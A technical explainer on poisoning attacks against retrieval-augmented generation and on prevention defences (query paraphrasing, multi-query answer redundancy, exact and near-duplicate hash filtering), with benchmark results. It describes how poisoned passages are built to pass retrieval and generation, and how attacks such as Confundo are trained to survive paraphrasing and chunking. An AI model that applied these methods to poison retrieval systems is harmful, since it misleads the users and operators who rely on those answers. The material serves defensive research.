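# Preventing poisoned answers in retrieval-augmented generation: query rewriting, duplicate filtering and voting over passages

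## How poisoned passages mislead a retrieval system, and where a defence can act

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of texts for passages relevant to a question and adds them to a language model's prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. Developers use RAG because a model's knowledge ends with its training data and because models sometimes invent facts. Google's AI Overviews and Microsoft's Bing chat work this way, as do many chatbots that answer from a company's internal files.

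The method also lets attackers influence the answers. Anyone who can add text to the collection, by editing a Wikipedia page, putting up a website or saving a file on a company drive, can plant a false passage that the search may later retrieve. Researchers call this poisoning. Some defences try to identify false passages and remove them. Others reword the question before the search, delete identical texts, or answer from each passage separately and put the answers to a vote, all without judging which passages are false.

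### From question to answer

To answer a question such as "What is the highest mountain?", a retrieval-augmented system searches a collection of passages called its knowledge base. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that gave the poisoning attack its standard form, mainly uses a knowledge base of 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia. An encoder, which is a small neural network, turns each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together.

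The question goes through an encoder too. The retriever, the component that does the searching, then gives every passage $T$ a score against the question $Q$:

$$S(Q,T) = \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(T)\big)$$

Here $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders for questions and passages (one network can encode both), and Sim measures how close two lists of numbers are, usually by dot product or cosine. The retriever keeps the k passages with the highest scores, and k is 5 in most of the experiments. For the mountain question, the five might include an article on Mount Everest, a list of the tallest peaks and a passage on the Himalayas.

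The system now assembles a prompt from the question, the five passages and an instruction. *PoisonedRAG* instructs the model to give a short answer based on the passages, and to say "I don't know" if they don't contain the answer. The model replies "Mount Everest".

The score $S(Q,T)$ does not measure whether a passage is true. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, illustrate the attack with a planted claim that the highest mountain is Mount Fuji. A passage containing that claim is about as close to the question as one with the correct answer, so the retriever can rank it just as high. The same problem can occur without an attacker. Google's AI Overviews once suggested putting glue on pizza, which Xiang and colleagues attribute to unreliable content on indexed web pages.

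### The two conditions

In the attack that Zou and colleagues study, the attacker picks a target question and a target answer, then adds N poisoned passages for that question to the knowledge base. Each passage must meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that the passage's embedding is close enough to the question's embedding to put it among the top k, the only passages the model receives. The generation condition is that the model gives the target answer when it has the passage as context. Zou and colleagues check this with the poisoned passage alone in the prompt, reasoning that a passage that works alone is more likely to work alongside others.

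The two conditions can conflict, since a text could closely resemble the question without containing an answer. PoisonedRAG therefore builds each passage from two parts, one for each condition, and also tests each part alone. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of questions answerable from Wikipedia, passages with only the retrieval part filled all five places, but the model gave the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. Passages with only the generation part filled about half the places and succeeded on 69% of questions. Passages with both parts succeeded on 97%.

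But on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one article, the generation part alone succeeded every time, because the retriever picked up nearly all the passages that contained only that part. A false passage sometimes ranks high enough just by being on topic.

### What the attacker knows, and how often the attack worked

*PoisonedRAG* assumes an attacker who knows the target question and can insert text into the knowledge base but cannot read it, and who cannot query the language model or inspect its parameters. In the black-box version, the attacker cannot access the retriever either. The white-box version gives the attacker the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when a developer uses a publicly available retriever. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, and the attack needs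 only a handful.

PoisonedRAG's main result is now dated, but it shaped the defences that followed. The paper tested 100 questions with short factual answers, planting five poisoned passages for each (N = 5) among 2,681,468 clean ones and retrieving five passages per question (k = 5). With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. Without an attack, it answered 70% correctly. Across eight models of the time, black-box success on the same benchmark ranged from 88% to 97%. Giving the attacker access to the retriever's parameters did not change the PaLM 2 figure.

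An operator who spot-checked ordinary questions would also have missed the attack. When Zou and colleagues put 1,000 questions that the attack did not target to the poisoned system, black-box passages appeared in the results for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers.

Five poisoned passages among 2.7 million can mislead the model because it receives only the five passages retrieved for each question. In this experiment, 96% of the retrieved passages were poisoned, so for most questions the model had no clean passage. A separate test shows how much the share of poisoned passages matters by fixing their number among the five retrieved, written k′ from here on. The figures are for the black-box attack on Natural Questions.

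| Poisoned passages among the five retrieved (k′) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |

A single poisoned passage among four clean ones still produced the attacker's answer about half the time, so the model doesn't simply follow the majority of what it reads. Part of the reason is that clean passages often don't contain the correct answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that for most Natural Questions queries only one of the top five passages did, even without an attack. When they added passages with correct answers to the knowledge base, the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG fell from 62% to 11%, and to 3% when they added still more. The rate fell partly because correct passages displaced poisoned ones from the top five, and partly because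 the model had better evidence. Retrieving more passages without improving the knowledge base helps less. Zou and colleagues still measured a 41% attack success rate on HotpotQA with 50 retrieved passages, only about a tenth of them poisoned.

The 62% starting point in that comparison is well below the original 97%. Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini because PaLM 2 was no longer available, and they think this change probably explains the drop. Newer models are still vulnerable. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) planted a single PoisonedRAG passage per question and tested eight models on Natural Questions. The attack's success rate ranged from 33% to 68%, with GPT-5.2 at 55% and GPT-5.5 at 46%. For PaLM 2, the rate had been 48% with one poisoned passage among its five. The comparison is rough because the question sets differ (Zhurekbay and colleagues kept only questions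 that the clean system answered correctly), but it gives no sign of much progress.

### Two ways to keep score

The 97% that Zou and colleagues reported is an attack success rate, the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the attacker's answer. The other common measure is accuracy under attack, the share of targeted questions that the system answers correctly while the poisoned passages are present. The two don't necessarily add up to 100%, because the model may give neither the correct answer, "Mount Everest", nor the attacker's answer, "Mount Fuji". It may abstain with "I don't know" or give a different wrong answer, such as "K2".

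If a defended system is asked 100 targeted questions and answers 45 correctly, gives the attacker's answer to 10, abstains on 35 and gives another wrong answer to the remaining 10, its attack success rate is 10% and its accuracy is 45%. A reader who saw only the attack success rate might think the system had answered 90 questions correctly. A system that replied "I don't know" to every question would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless.

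In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the undefended system gave the attacker's answer to 62% of the Natural Questions targets and the right answer to 27%. RobustRAG, the voting defence that Xiang and colleagues designed, halved attack success to 31% but raised accuracy only to 43%. Of the 31 percentage points that the attacker lost, 16 became correct answers and 15 became abstentions and unrelated mistakes.

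Whether an abstention is a good outcome depends on the use. A doctor would presumably prefer "I don't know" to a wrong dose. But *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) counts an unsupported refusal as a system failure, alongside a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues test a family of attacks designed to make the system refuse, and a defence that abstains readily would help these attacks succeed. Published results seldom show how often a defence abstains. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) points out that a defence can report near-zero attack success by refusing most questions, and that none of the papers it reviews gives the share of refusals.

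Another problem is that researchers usually measure an attack's success by string matching, which counts any reply containing the attacker's answer, even one that rejects it. If the attacker's answer is "Mount Fuji", the reply "One source claims Mount Fuji, but the highest mountain is Mount Everest" counts as a success. Zou and colleagues compared string matching with their own reading of the answers and found modest gaps, for example 97% by string matching against 92% by reading for GPT-4. The gap can be much wider with a defence in place, since a defended model may mention the false claim in order to reject it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, scored the same saved answers both by string matching and with a language model as judge, using 100 HotpotQA questions with one poisoned passage each. They tested TrustRAG, a defence that filters the retrieved passages and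 then has the model resolve conflicts among them. By string matching, TrustRAG made no difference, as 60 answers contained the attacker's target with or without it. The judge classed 35 of the undefended answers as endorsing the target, against 11 of the defended ones.

Accuracy under attack is more informative than attack success if only one figure is available, because only accuracy counts refusals as failures. It needs to be compared with accuracy on a clean knowledge base, since a system that gets 70% right without an attack shouldn't be penalised for the other 30%.

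### Prevention, detection and the three points of defence

*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) divides defences into two types. Prevention-based defences change how the system processes questions or passages so that an attack is less likely to work, without identifying the poisoned passages. Detection-based defences look for those passages and remove them. Query rewriting, duplicate filtering and RobustRAG count as prevention in this scheme.

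Duplicate filtering fits less neatly in that group because it does remove texts. But it removes them for being identical, so a true passage that appears twice loses a copy just as a false one does. Zhang and colleagues instead use three categories, one for defences that optimise prompts and retrieval procedures, one for detection and one for hybrids. They call TrustRAG a hybrid, while Cheng and colleagues treat it as detection. The two-way division is more useful here because it depends only on whether the defence has to tell false passages from true ones, which is hard when the false ones are fluent and on topic.

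Each of the three prevention methods acts at a different stage of the pipeline. Duplicate filtering works on the knowledge base before any query arrives. The system computes a short fingerprint of every text and deletes repeats. This affects the retrieval condition only indirectly, because one copy of the Mount Fuji passage survives and ranks as high as before, but its duplicates no longer take up other places in the top k. If an attacker had planted the same text five times, filtering would cut k′ from 5 to 1. Judging by the table above, this alone could reduce attack success from near certainty to about half. Filtering would have no effect if the attacker worded the five passages differently.

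Query rewriting targets the retrieval condition. A language model rewords the question, perhaps as "Which peak on Earth has the greatest elevation?", and the retriever searches with the new wording. A passage fitted to the original question may then score lower and drop out of the top k. But a good rewording keeps the question's meaning, and embeddings are designed to place texts of similar meaning close together, so the poisoned passage could still score highly. The HotpotQA result is also discouraging, because passages with no retrieval part still reached the top five. Zou and colleagues tested both rewriting and duplicate filtering against their own attack and judged them insufficient.

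Voting changes how the answer is generated and leaves retrieval unchanged. Xiang and colleagues assume that the attacker has already met the retrieval condition, with up to k′ poisoned passages in the top k, and knows the defence in full. Instead of placing all the passages in one prompt, the system answers from separate groups of passages and then combines the answers. The Mount Fuji passage can still produce "Mount Fuji" from its own group, but it can no longer affect how the model reads the Everest article in another. This makes the generation condition harder to meet, because a poisoned passage that misleads the model in its own group must now also have its answer win the vote.

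Voting over passages depends on having useful clean passages to count, and Xiang and colleagues accept that the problem is tractable only when these outnumber the poisoned ones. That condition was not met in the original PoisonedRAG experiment, where nearly all five retrieved passages were poisoned.

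## Rewriting the question before the search

Query rewriting changes what the retriever searches for and is meant to get clean passages back into the top k. The idea comes from work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to answer requests it should refuse. In one kind of jailbreak, a program tunes a string of odd-looking characters until adding it to a harmful request makes the model start its reply with something like "Sure, here is". *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) proposed having a second model paraphrase the prompt before the target model sees it. The paraphrase keeps the request's meaning but destroys the string, which only works in something close to its exact form.

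Zou and colleagues adapted this to retrieval. In their example, a language model turns "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" into "Who holds the position of Chief Executive Officer at OpenAI?", and the system searches with that. Black-box PoisonedRAG passages open with an exact copy of the target question, so rewording the question is meant to make them match less well and drop out of the results. Zou and colleagues left the texts in the knowledge base unchanged because paraphrasing millions of them would take too much computation.

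Paraphrasing a jailbreak damages the attack because the attacker's string is in the prompt. In a retrieval system, the attacker's text is in the knowledge base, so paraphrasing changes only a harmless question and leaves the poisoned passage intact. The defence therefore depends mainly on the new question not retrieving that passage.

### The test against PoisonedRAG

Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 write five paraphrases of each of their 100 target questions per benchmark. The attacker had written the poisoned passages for the original wording of the questions. The rest of the set-up matched their main experiment (N = 5, k = 5, PaLM 2). Besides Natural Questions and HotpotQA, they used MS MARCO, a benchmark of questions people typed into Bing.

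They also measured retrieval with an F1 score, which combines the share of retrieved passages that are poisoned with the share of planted passages that the retriever found. Because N and k are both 5 here, the two shares are equal, and the F1 score is the average fraction of the five retrieved passages that are poisoned.

| Benchmark | Attack | Attack success, original → reworded | F1, original → reworded |
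|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | black-box | 97% → 87% | 0.96 → 0.83 |
| Natural Questions | white-box | 97% → 93% | 1.00 → 0.94 |
| HotpotQA | black-box | 99% → 93% | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| HotpotQA | white-box | 94% → 86% | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| MS MARCO | black-box | 91% → 79% | 0.89 → 0.70 |
| MS MARCO | white-box | 90% → 81% | 0.94 → 0.80 |

Rewording lowered attack success by 4 to 12 percentage points, but attacks still succeeded at least 79% of the time. On Natural Questions, the black-box F1 scores imply that the average k′ fell from 4.8 to about 4.2. A success rate of 87% is roughly what the earlier test with a fixed k′ would predict.

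On HotpotQA, attack success fell by 6 to 8 points even though poisoned passages still filled all five places after the rewording, so retrieval can't explain the drop. The system also gives the reworded question to the answering model, which means the question in the prompt no longer matches the copy at the top of each black-box passage. Zou and colleagues suspect that this copy influences the model's answer as well as helping the passage get retrieved, so losing the match may weaken the attack slightly. Some paraphrases may also have changed the question's meaning enough that the attacker's answer no longer fitted.

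### Why the poisoned passages stay near the top

A good paraphrase keeps the question's meaning, and the retriever ranks passages by meaning. To illustrate the effect on the ranking with invented scores, suppose the retriever uses cosine similarity, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction, and k is 5.

| Passage | Score with "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" | Score with the reworded question |
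|---|---|---|
| Poisoned A | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Poisoned B | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Poisoned C | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Poisoned D | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Poisoned E | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Clean news report on OpenAI's leadership | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Clean encyclopedia article on OpenAI | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Rewriting the question lowers each poisoned passage's score by 0.07 to 0.11. Only one drops out of the top five, because the others originally scored so far above the clean texts. The model now receives four poisoned passages and one clean one instead of five poisoned ones.

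Geometry limits how far a passage can fall. Write θ for the angle between the embeddings of the original question Q and the reworded question Q′, and φ for the angle between Q and a passage P. The angle between Q′ and P can't exceed θ + φ, so as long as that sum is at most 180°:

$$\mathrm{Sim}(Q',P) \ge \cos(\theta + \varphi)$$

If the two questions have a similarity of 0.95, θ is about 18°. Passage A has a similarity of 0.90 to the original question, so φ is about 26°. The angle between passage A and the reworded question is then at most about 44°, so passage A scores at least 0.72 for any rewording with a similarity of 0.95 or more to the original. A defender could allow looser rewordings, but these would also match the honest passages less reliably.

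The false statement that makes up the rest of a PoisonedRAG passage also stays relevant however the user phrases the question. When Zou and colleagues planted these statements without the copied question, the poisoned passages still filled 99% of the places in the retrieved results on HotpotQA, 48% on Natural Questions and 36% on MS MARCO. Rewording the question didn't reduce retrieval of the black-box attack's passages on HotpotQA, but reduced it somewhat on Natural Questions and most on MS MARCO, so it seems to help most where the passages rely most on the copied question.

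Those stripped-down passages also show roughly how much paraphrasing the question could weaken the attack. They produced the attacker's answer for 57% of the targets on MS MARCO and for more on the other two benchmarks. Even if paraphrasing made the copied question useless, the attack would still succeed about that often.

### Tests on other attacks

Later evidence is, if anything, less favourable. Zhang and colleagues tested paraphrasing against 13 attacks, using GPT-4o-mini both to reword the questions and to answer them. Black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of the Natural Questions targets with or without the defence, and accuracy fell from 27% to 25% with it. The seven attacks that aim at a specific wrong answer had an average success rate on Natural Questions of 78% without paraphrasing and 79% with it. On MS MARCO, their average fell from 82% to 75%.

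Some attacks did better against reworded questions. The success rate of AGGD, a white-box attack that tunes its passages to the retriever in much the same way as PoisonedRAG, rose from 51% to 60% on Natural Questions. I'd be wary of reading much into a single rise of this size on 100 questions, but it's hard to reconcile with the idea that paraphrasing reliably keeps poisoned passages out of the results.

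The effect on retrieval is easier to see when each question has only one planted passage (N = 1). *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduces CorruptRAG, which plants passages that describe the correct answer as outdated, and compares its two variants with black-box PoisonedRAG. GPT-4o-mini did both the paraphrasing and the answering, and k was again 5. Recall here is the share of questions for which the planted passage reached the top five.

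| Benchmark | Attack | Attack success, original → reworded | Recall, original → reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | PoisonedRAG | 69% → 65% | 99% → 91% |
| Natural Questions | CorruptRAG-AS | 97% → 91% | 98% → 99% |
| Natural Questions | CorruptRAG-AK | 95% → 90% | 98% → 98% |
| HotpotQA | PoisonedRAG | 83% → 84% | 100% → 100% |
| HotpotQA | CorruptRAG-AS | 98% → 95% | 100% → 100% |
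| HotpotQA | CorruptRAG-AK | 97% → 96% | 100% → 100% |
| MS MARCO | PoisonedRAG | 69% → 54% | 97% → 80% |
| MS MARCO | CorruptRAG-AS | 92% → 74% | 95% → 82% |
| MS MARCO | CorruptRAG-AK | 96% → 79% | 99% → 88% |

Rewording again helps most on MS MARCO. For PoisonedRAG, nearly all of the improvement there comes from retrieval, where the defence kept the planted passage from reaching the model on about one question in six. When the passage did reach the model, its rough success rate, calculated by dividing attack success by recall, fell only from 71% to 68%.

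### When exact wording does matter

Rewording should work better against an attack that depends on a particular string, as it does against jailbreaks. The clearest case in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues is AgentPoison, which optimises a trigger string so that any question containing it retrieves the poisoned passages. In the benchmark, these passages contained instructions to refuse to answer. Paraphrasing the question cut the refusal rate from 99% to 48% on Natural Questions, from 100% to 25% on HotpotQA and from 100% to 32% on MS MARCO. Accuracy on HotpotQA rose from zero to 68%. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the drop in refusals, but the likely reason is that a model asked to paraphrase a question leaves out or alters a meaningless string.

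It doesn't always work even here. On BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, 81% of the questions still ended in a refusal.

Rewriting the question does not consistently weaken white-box PoisonedRAG more than the black-box version, although the white-box attack should be more fragile because the attacker has adjusted the passage to fit one question's embedding. In Zou and colleagues' own test on Natural Questions, the white-box attack lost 4 points and the black-box attack lost 10. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the white-box attack lost more on MS MARCO (13 points against 8), and on Natural Questions neither changed by more than a point.

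There is also some evidence that paraphrasing reduces accuracy. Phantom, another attack that relies on trigger words, failed completely in this benchmark even without a defence, because the retriever never picked up its passages. With paraphrasing, the system replied "I don't know" to 30% of the Natural Questions targets, and accuracy fell from 99% to 69%. The rewording itself may have caused many of these refusals. Zhang and colleagues mention that adding triggers to questions often made even an unpoisoned system refuse, so the loss of accuracy is probably smaller for ordinary questions.

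More drastic rewriting may give more protection. Chatbots often have to rewrite a follow-up such as "And who runs it now?" into a question that makes sense on its own before they can search. Zhang and colleagues simulated five-turn conversations in which the last question asked for the same fact as the target question but in very different words, often with pronouns in place of names. The system then rewrote that last question using the earlier turns. The attacks were less effective in this setting, and Zhang and colleagues attributed this to the rewriting, which made passages written for the target question harder to retrieve. However, the model also had access to the earlier turns, so harder retrieval may not fully explain the result.

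### Attacks that anticipate rewording

An attacker who expects users or defenders to change the wording can prepare for it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, fine-tuned a small language model to write poisoned texts, using reinforcement learning. The model's reward rises when a text is similar to the target question, when it leads a stand-in system to give the attacker's answer, and when it reads fluently. A further term covers rewording. For a poisoned text P and a set V(Q) of paraphrases of the question, it is

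$$R_{\mathrm{lex}}(P) = \mathbb{E}_{Q' \in V(Q)}\big[R_{\mathrm{ret}}(P;Q') + R_{\mathrm{gen}}(P;Q')\big]$$

where the first term in the brackets rewards retrieval and the second rewards the attacker's answer. A text earns a high reward only if it satisfies both of PoisonedRAG's conditions on average across the paraphrases. In terms of the invented scores above, the training looks for a passage that keeps its lead over the clean texts in the whole neighbourhood of the question. The attacker needs no access to the target system. Hu and colleagues used three public retrievers as stand-ins, and the resulting texts also worked against retrievers that had played no part in the training.

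Confundo was tested on questions about Harry Potter, with one planted text of about 30 words per question, k = 3 and Llama 3 8B as the answering model. It succeeded on 88% of the questions in their original wording, while the best of four earlier attacks succeeded on 54%. When the system paraphrased the questions as a defence, Confundo still succeeded on 81%. Paraphrasing the retrieved passages as well reduced this to 73%.

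The same paper reports the best result for rewording against ordinary poisoning. In a separate test, rewording the questions reduced the success of earlier attacks, including PoisonedRAG, by 40–50%, but reduced Confundo's by only 7%. The drop for the earlier attacks is far larger than Zou and colleagues or Zhang and colleagues found. The set-up probably explains much of the difference. Hu and colleagues hid each poisoned text in a longer document, and the system split documents into chunks of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, before storing them. A chunk might contain only half of the poisoned text, or mix it with unrelated sentences. This weakens the chunk's lead over clean ones, and the system retrieves only three chunks, so a modest loss of similarity can be enough to exclude it.

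This suggests that the earlier tests somewhat understated how well rewording works, since they stored each poisoned passage whole. That helps defenders little, however, because an attacker can train poisoned texts to withstand chunking. Confundo's training splits each text at random and rewards the more effective piece.

*POISONCRAFT* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who wants the system to recommend a fraudulent website whatever the user asks, rather than only for a target question, while the rest of the answer stays correct. Each planted text has three parts. An opening passage urges the model to recommend the site, a list of common words makes the text broadly similar to many questions, and a string of optimised characters raises its average similarity to a batch of sample questions on one topic. The attacker collects these samples in advance, without seeing users'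 actual questions.

In principle, paraphrasing should help little against this attack. The attacker hasn't fitted the text to any one wording, so a reworded question is just another question from the same broad range. The optimised string does depend on its exact characters, but it is in the knowledge base, so rewriting the question doesn't change it. However, the attack requires a retriever's parameters, although Shao and colleagues found that the texts also work on other retrievers to some extent. It also poisons 0.5% of the knowledge base, which would be about 13,400 texts in the Natural Questions collection, compared with PoisonedRAG's five per question.

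### Searching for more evidence

All of these tests replace the original question with a reworded one and then rely on whatever the new search returns. *Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Weller, Khan and colleagues, 2022) instead keeps the original question, adds about ten reworded ones, and compares the answers that the different searches support.

Rewriting the question can help because large collections state the same fact in many places and an attacker is unlikely to reach all of them. If someone changes the birthplace on Barack Obama's Wikipedia page, the page on his mother, Ann Dunham, may still have it right. A close paraphrase of "Where was Barack Obama born?" will probably lead back to the vandalised page, so Weller and colleagues prompted GPT-3 for "wildly diverse questions" with the same answer. Some of the generated questions had different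 answers. For "In which year did Picasso die?", the output included questions about how old Picasso was when he died and what he died of. This does little harm, because the system uses the new questions only to find passages and then answers the original question from those passages.

The procedure runs as follows, with k = 100 passages per search.

1. A language model writes about ten new questions.
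2. The retriever fetches 100 passages for the original question and another 100 for each new one.
3. The answering model answers the original question from each set of passages separately. Call the answer from the original search a₀ and the others a₁ to a₁₀.
4. For each answer, the system counts how many passages in its set contain that answer as a string. Call this count rᵢ.
5. If r₀ is more than 5, the system returns a₀. Otherwise it takes a majority vote among the other answers whose own count is more than 5.

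Weller and colleagues call the counting step Confidence from Answer Redundancy. The test is crude, but with one poisoned article per question on Natural Questions, answers that passed it were right around 65 percentage points more often than answers that failed it.

The experiments used questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, with Wikipedia as the knowledge base. Two retrieval-based question-answering models of the time, FiD and ATLAS, gave the answers. The attack altered existing articles, whereas PoisonedRAG plants new texts. In between 1 and 100 of the articles that the original question retrieved, a program replaced every mention of the correct answer with another name, date or number of the same type. Weller and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly without poisoning, so every score would be 100% without an attack. They scored by exact match, which counts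 an answer only if it is identical to an accepted one. These are the results for FiD on TriviaQA.

| Poisoned articles | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.0% | 61.7% | 49.4% | 31.6% | 13.8% |
| One new question in place of the original | 79.4% | 53.0% | 42.7% | 34.4% | 28.9% |
| Majority vote over the new questions | 83.8% | 58.9% | 48.2% | 35.2% | 28.9% |
| Answer redundancy | 90.8% | 71.1% | 62.8% | 47.5% | 33.2% |

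Answer redundancy performed best of these methods at every level of poisoning, and its largest gain, 19.4 points, came when the attacker had poisoned everything retrieved for the original question. On Natural Questions, which was harder, the method with FiD raised exact match from 50.1% to 63.9% with one poisoned article, but only from 2.6% to 9.1% with 100.

The second row most closely resembles the paraphrasing defence, and it shows why replacing a question differs from adding to it. With up to ten poisoned articles, searching with one new question was worse than doing nothing. A question chosen to be different often retrieves less useful passages, and the system discards the original results, which might have been fine. Replacing the question helped only when the original results were so poisoned that almost anything else was better. Answer redundancy keeps the original answer when the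 passages support it and uses the new searches when they don't.

The new passages account for only part of the improvement. Weller and colleagues also ran a version that put the new questions to only the original passages. On Natural Questions with one poisoned article, this version scored 65.3%, slightly more than the 63.9% with new passages. At that level of poisoning, the benefit seems to come from asking the question in several ways and discarding answers that few passages repeat. New passages mattered much more under heavy poisoning, raising the score on TriviaQA with 100 poisoned articles from 19.2% to 33.2%.

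The method requires a moderate amount of extra computation. The system makes one extra call to write the questions, then runs about ten more searches and generates ten more answers. Weller and colleagues found that even one additional question helped, and that a small open model, Vicuna, wrote questions that worked nearly as well as GPT-3's.

### If the attacker covers the new questions too

In these experiments, the attacker poisoned only articles that the original question retrieved, so articles that only the new questions reached stayed clean. A more careful attacker could ask a language model for similar questions, run the searches on a public copy of Wikipedia and poison those articles as well. Weller and colleagues didn't test this. If the new searches were as heavily poisoned as the original one, most of the 19-point gain would presumably disappear. With 100 poisoned articles, the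 attacker had altered nearly every retrieved passage that contained the answer, and the undefended system scored 13.8% on TriviaQA. It scored above zero mainly because FiD had learned some answers in training and the program missed some alternative names.

Planting new passages, as PoisonedRAG does, would be easier than editing so many articles. The redundancy test counts how often an answer appears, whether or not it is true, so it would take six planted passages with the same false answer to pass the threshold. If the model also gave that answer to the original question, the system would return it without consulting the other searches. An attacker could cover ten new questions with 60 more passages, six for each, and would probably need fewer, because 83% of the passages retrieved for Zou and colleagues' paraphrases on Natural Questions had been planted for the original wording.

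The planted passages would still have to mislead a model that is reading up to 94 others, many of which might contain the correct answer. That is a real obstacle, absent from Weller and colleagues' experiments, where the attacker replaces correct information instead of adding false information alongside it. But it may not reliably stop the attack, given how often PoisonedRAG still succeeded on HotpotQA with 50 retrieved passages.

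The method also depends on the fact appearing in many texts. Weller and colleagues chose benchmarks about well-known people and places, and they expect the method to work less well for obscure ones. A company's refund policy, for example, might appear in only one document, so rewriting the question would not find a second source to check it against.

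## Removing duplicate texts by hash

Weller and colleagues treat repetition as a sign that an answer is true, but an attacker can create repetition by planting the same false text several times. Duplicate filtering deletes these copies before anyone asks a question.

### How exact matching works

Comparing every text with every other would be slow, because the passages in the Natural Questions collection form about 3.6 trillion pairs. The filter instead computes a hash of each text, a fixed-length number that depends on every character. SHA-256, the function used in the tests below, produces a 256-bit hash. It is a cryptographic hash function, which means that nobody can feasibly find two different texts with the same hash.

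The system goes through the collection once, checks each text's hash against a table of the hashes it has already computed, and treats any match as a duplicate. Two different texts are too unlikely to share a hash for this to matter in practice. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, so the chance of even one such match among 2.7 million texts is around 3 in 10⁶⁵.

Similar texts do not have similar hashes. These two sentences differ only by a full stop:

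| Text | First 16 digits of the SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | d7a8fbb307d78094 |
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog. | ef537f25c895bfa7 |

The two hashes differ in all 16 of these digits, and nothing about them suggests that the sentences are related. The filter therefore catches only exact copies. A developer could catch this pair by removing punctuation and converting the text to lowercase before hashing, but a copy with "lazy" changed to "sleepy" would still get past the filter.

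### Keeping one copy or deleting them all

Zou and colleagues say their filter removes texts with the same hash value. This could mean that it keeps one copy of each text or deletes every copy.

If the filter keeps one copy of each duplicated text, one copy of a poisoned passage remains, but very little legitimate content is lost. A refund policy that appears on 40 product pages stays in the knowledge base once, and the system can still retrieve it. Removing the other 39 copies would affect only a method that counts passages, such as Weller and colleagues' redundancy test, and those copies were not independent sources.

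Deleting every copy removes repeated poisoned texts completely, but it also removes legitimate texts that appear more than once, such as a refund policy. An attacker could exploit this by pasting an exact copy of a true passage into the knowledge base, which would make the system delete both. Keeping one copy is safer for any collection that outsiders can add to.

### Tests of the exact filter

PoisonedRAG's passages for a question come from separate requests to a language model, so Zou and colleagues thought that some might be identical. When they applied the SHA-256 filter in their standard set-up, attack success stayed exactly the same on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, in both the black-box and white-box settings. The share of retrieved passages that were poisoned didn't change either, so the filter probably removed no poisoned passages.

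The black-box passages for a question all begin with the same words, but GPT-4 wrote a different false statement for each one, so their full-text hashes differ. However, Cheng and colleagues recorded a small benefit from hash filtering against PoisonedRAG, with accuracy of 13–21% compared with zero without a defense.

Shao and colleagues ran the same filter against POISONCRAFT, an attack that succeeds when the answer recommends the attacker's website. With Contriever as the retriever and k = 5, the attack succeeded on 31.9% of Natural Questions queries and 96.4% of HotpotQA queries, with or without the filter. The researchers attribute this to the structural diversity of the planted texts. However, the texts may differ only in the optimised string at the end, since the rest follows a template, and that difference is enough to change the hash.

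Exact filtering helps when an attacker plants copies. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) attacks systems that retrieve pairs of images and texts. In one version of the attack, every poisoned pair for a question contains the image that the user submits with that question. The filter hashed the images and removed pairs with duplicate images, which left one poisoned pair per question. Attack success fell from 98% to 54% on InfoSeek, a benchmark of questions about images, and accuracy rose from 2% to 42%. On OVEN, a second benchmark, attack success fell only from 96% to 78%, so the one remaining pair was often enough for the attack to succeed.

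The filter had no effect on a second version of the attack, which uses a different generated image in each pair. An attacker could presumably keep using the more effective version by altering one pixel in each copy of the image.

### Matching texts that are almost the same

The natural extension is to look for texts that are nearly identical. A common measure is Jaccard similarity. The system lists every sequence of three consecutive words in each text and divides the number of sequences that the two texts share by the number that appear in either:

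$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

"The highest mountain in the world is Mount Fuji in Japan" contains nine three-word sequences. Replacing "highest" with "tallest" changes two of them, so the two versions share seven of their eleven distinct sequences, and their Jaccard similarity (J) is 0.64.

Computing J for trillions of pairs would again be too slow, so the system estimates it with a faster method called MinHash. It applies a hash function to every sequence in a text and keeps only the lowest value. Every sequence from the two texts is equally likely to have the lowest value, and the two texts' lowest values match only if that sequence appears in both. The probability of a match is therefore J. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a collection of Somali web pages, repeats this with 64 hash functions, so each text gets a signature of 64 numbers. The fraction of positions where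 two signatures agree estimates J, with a standard error of about 0.06 when J is 0.5.

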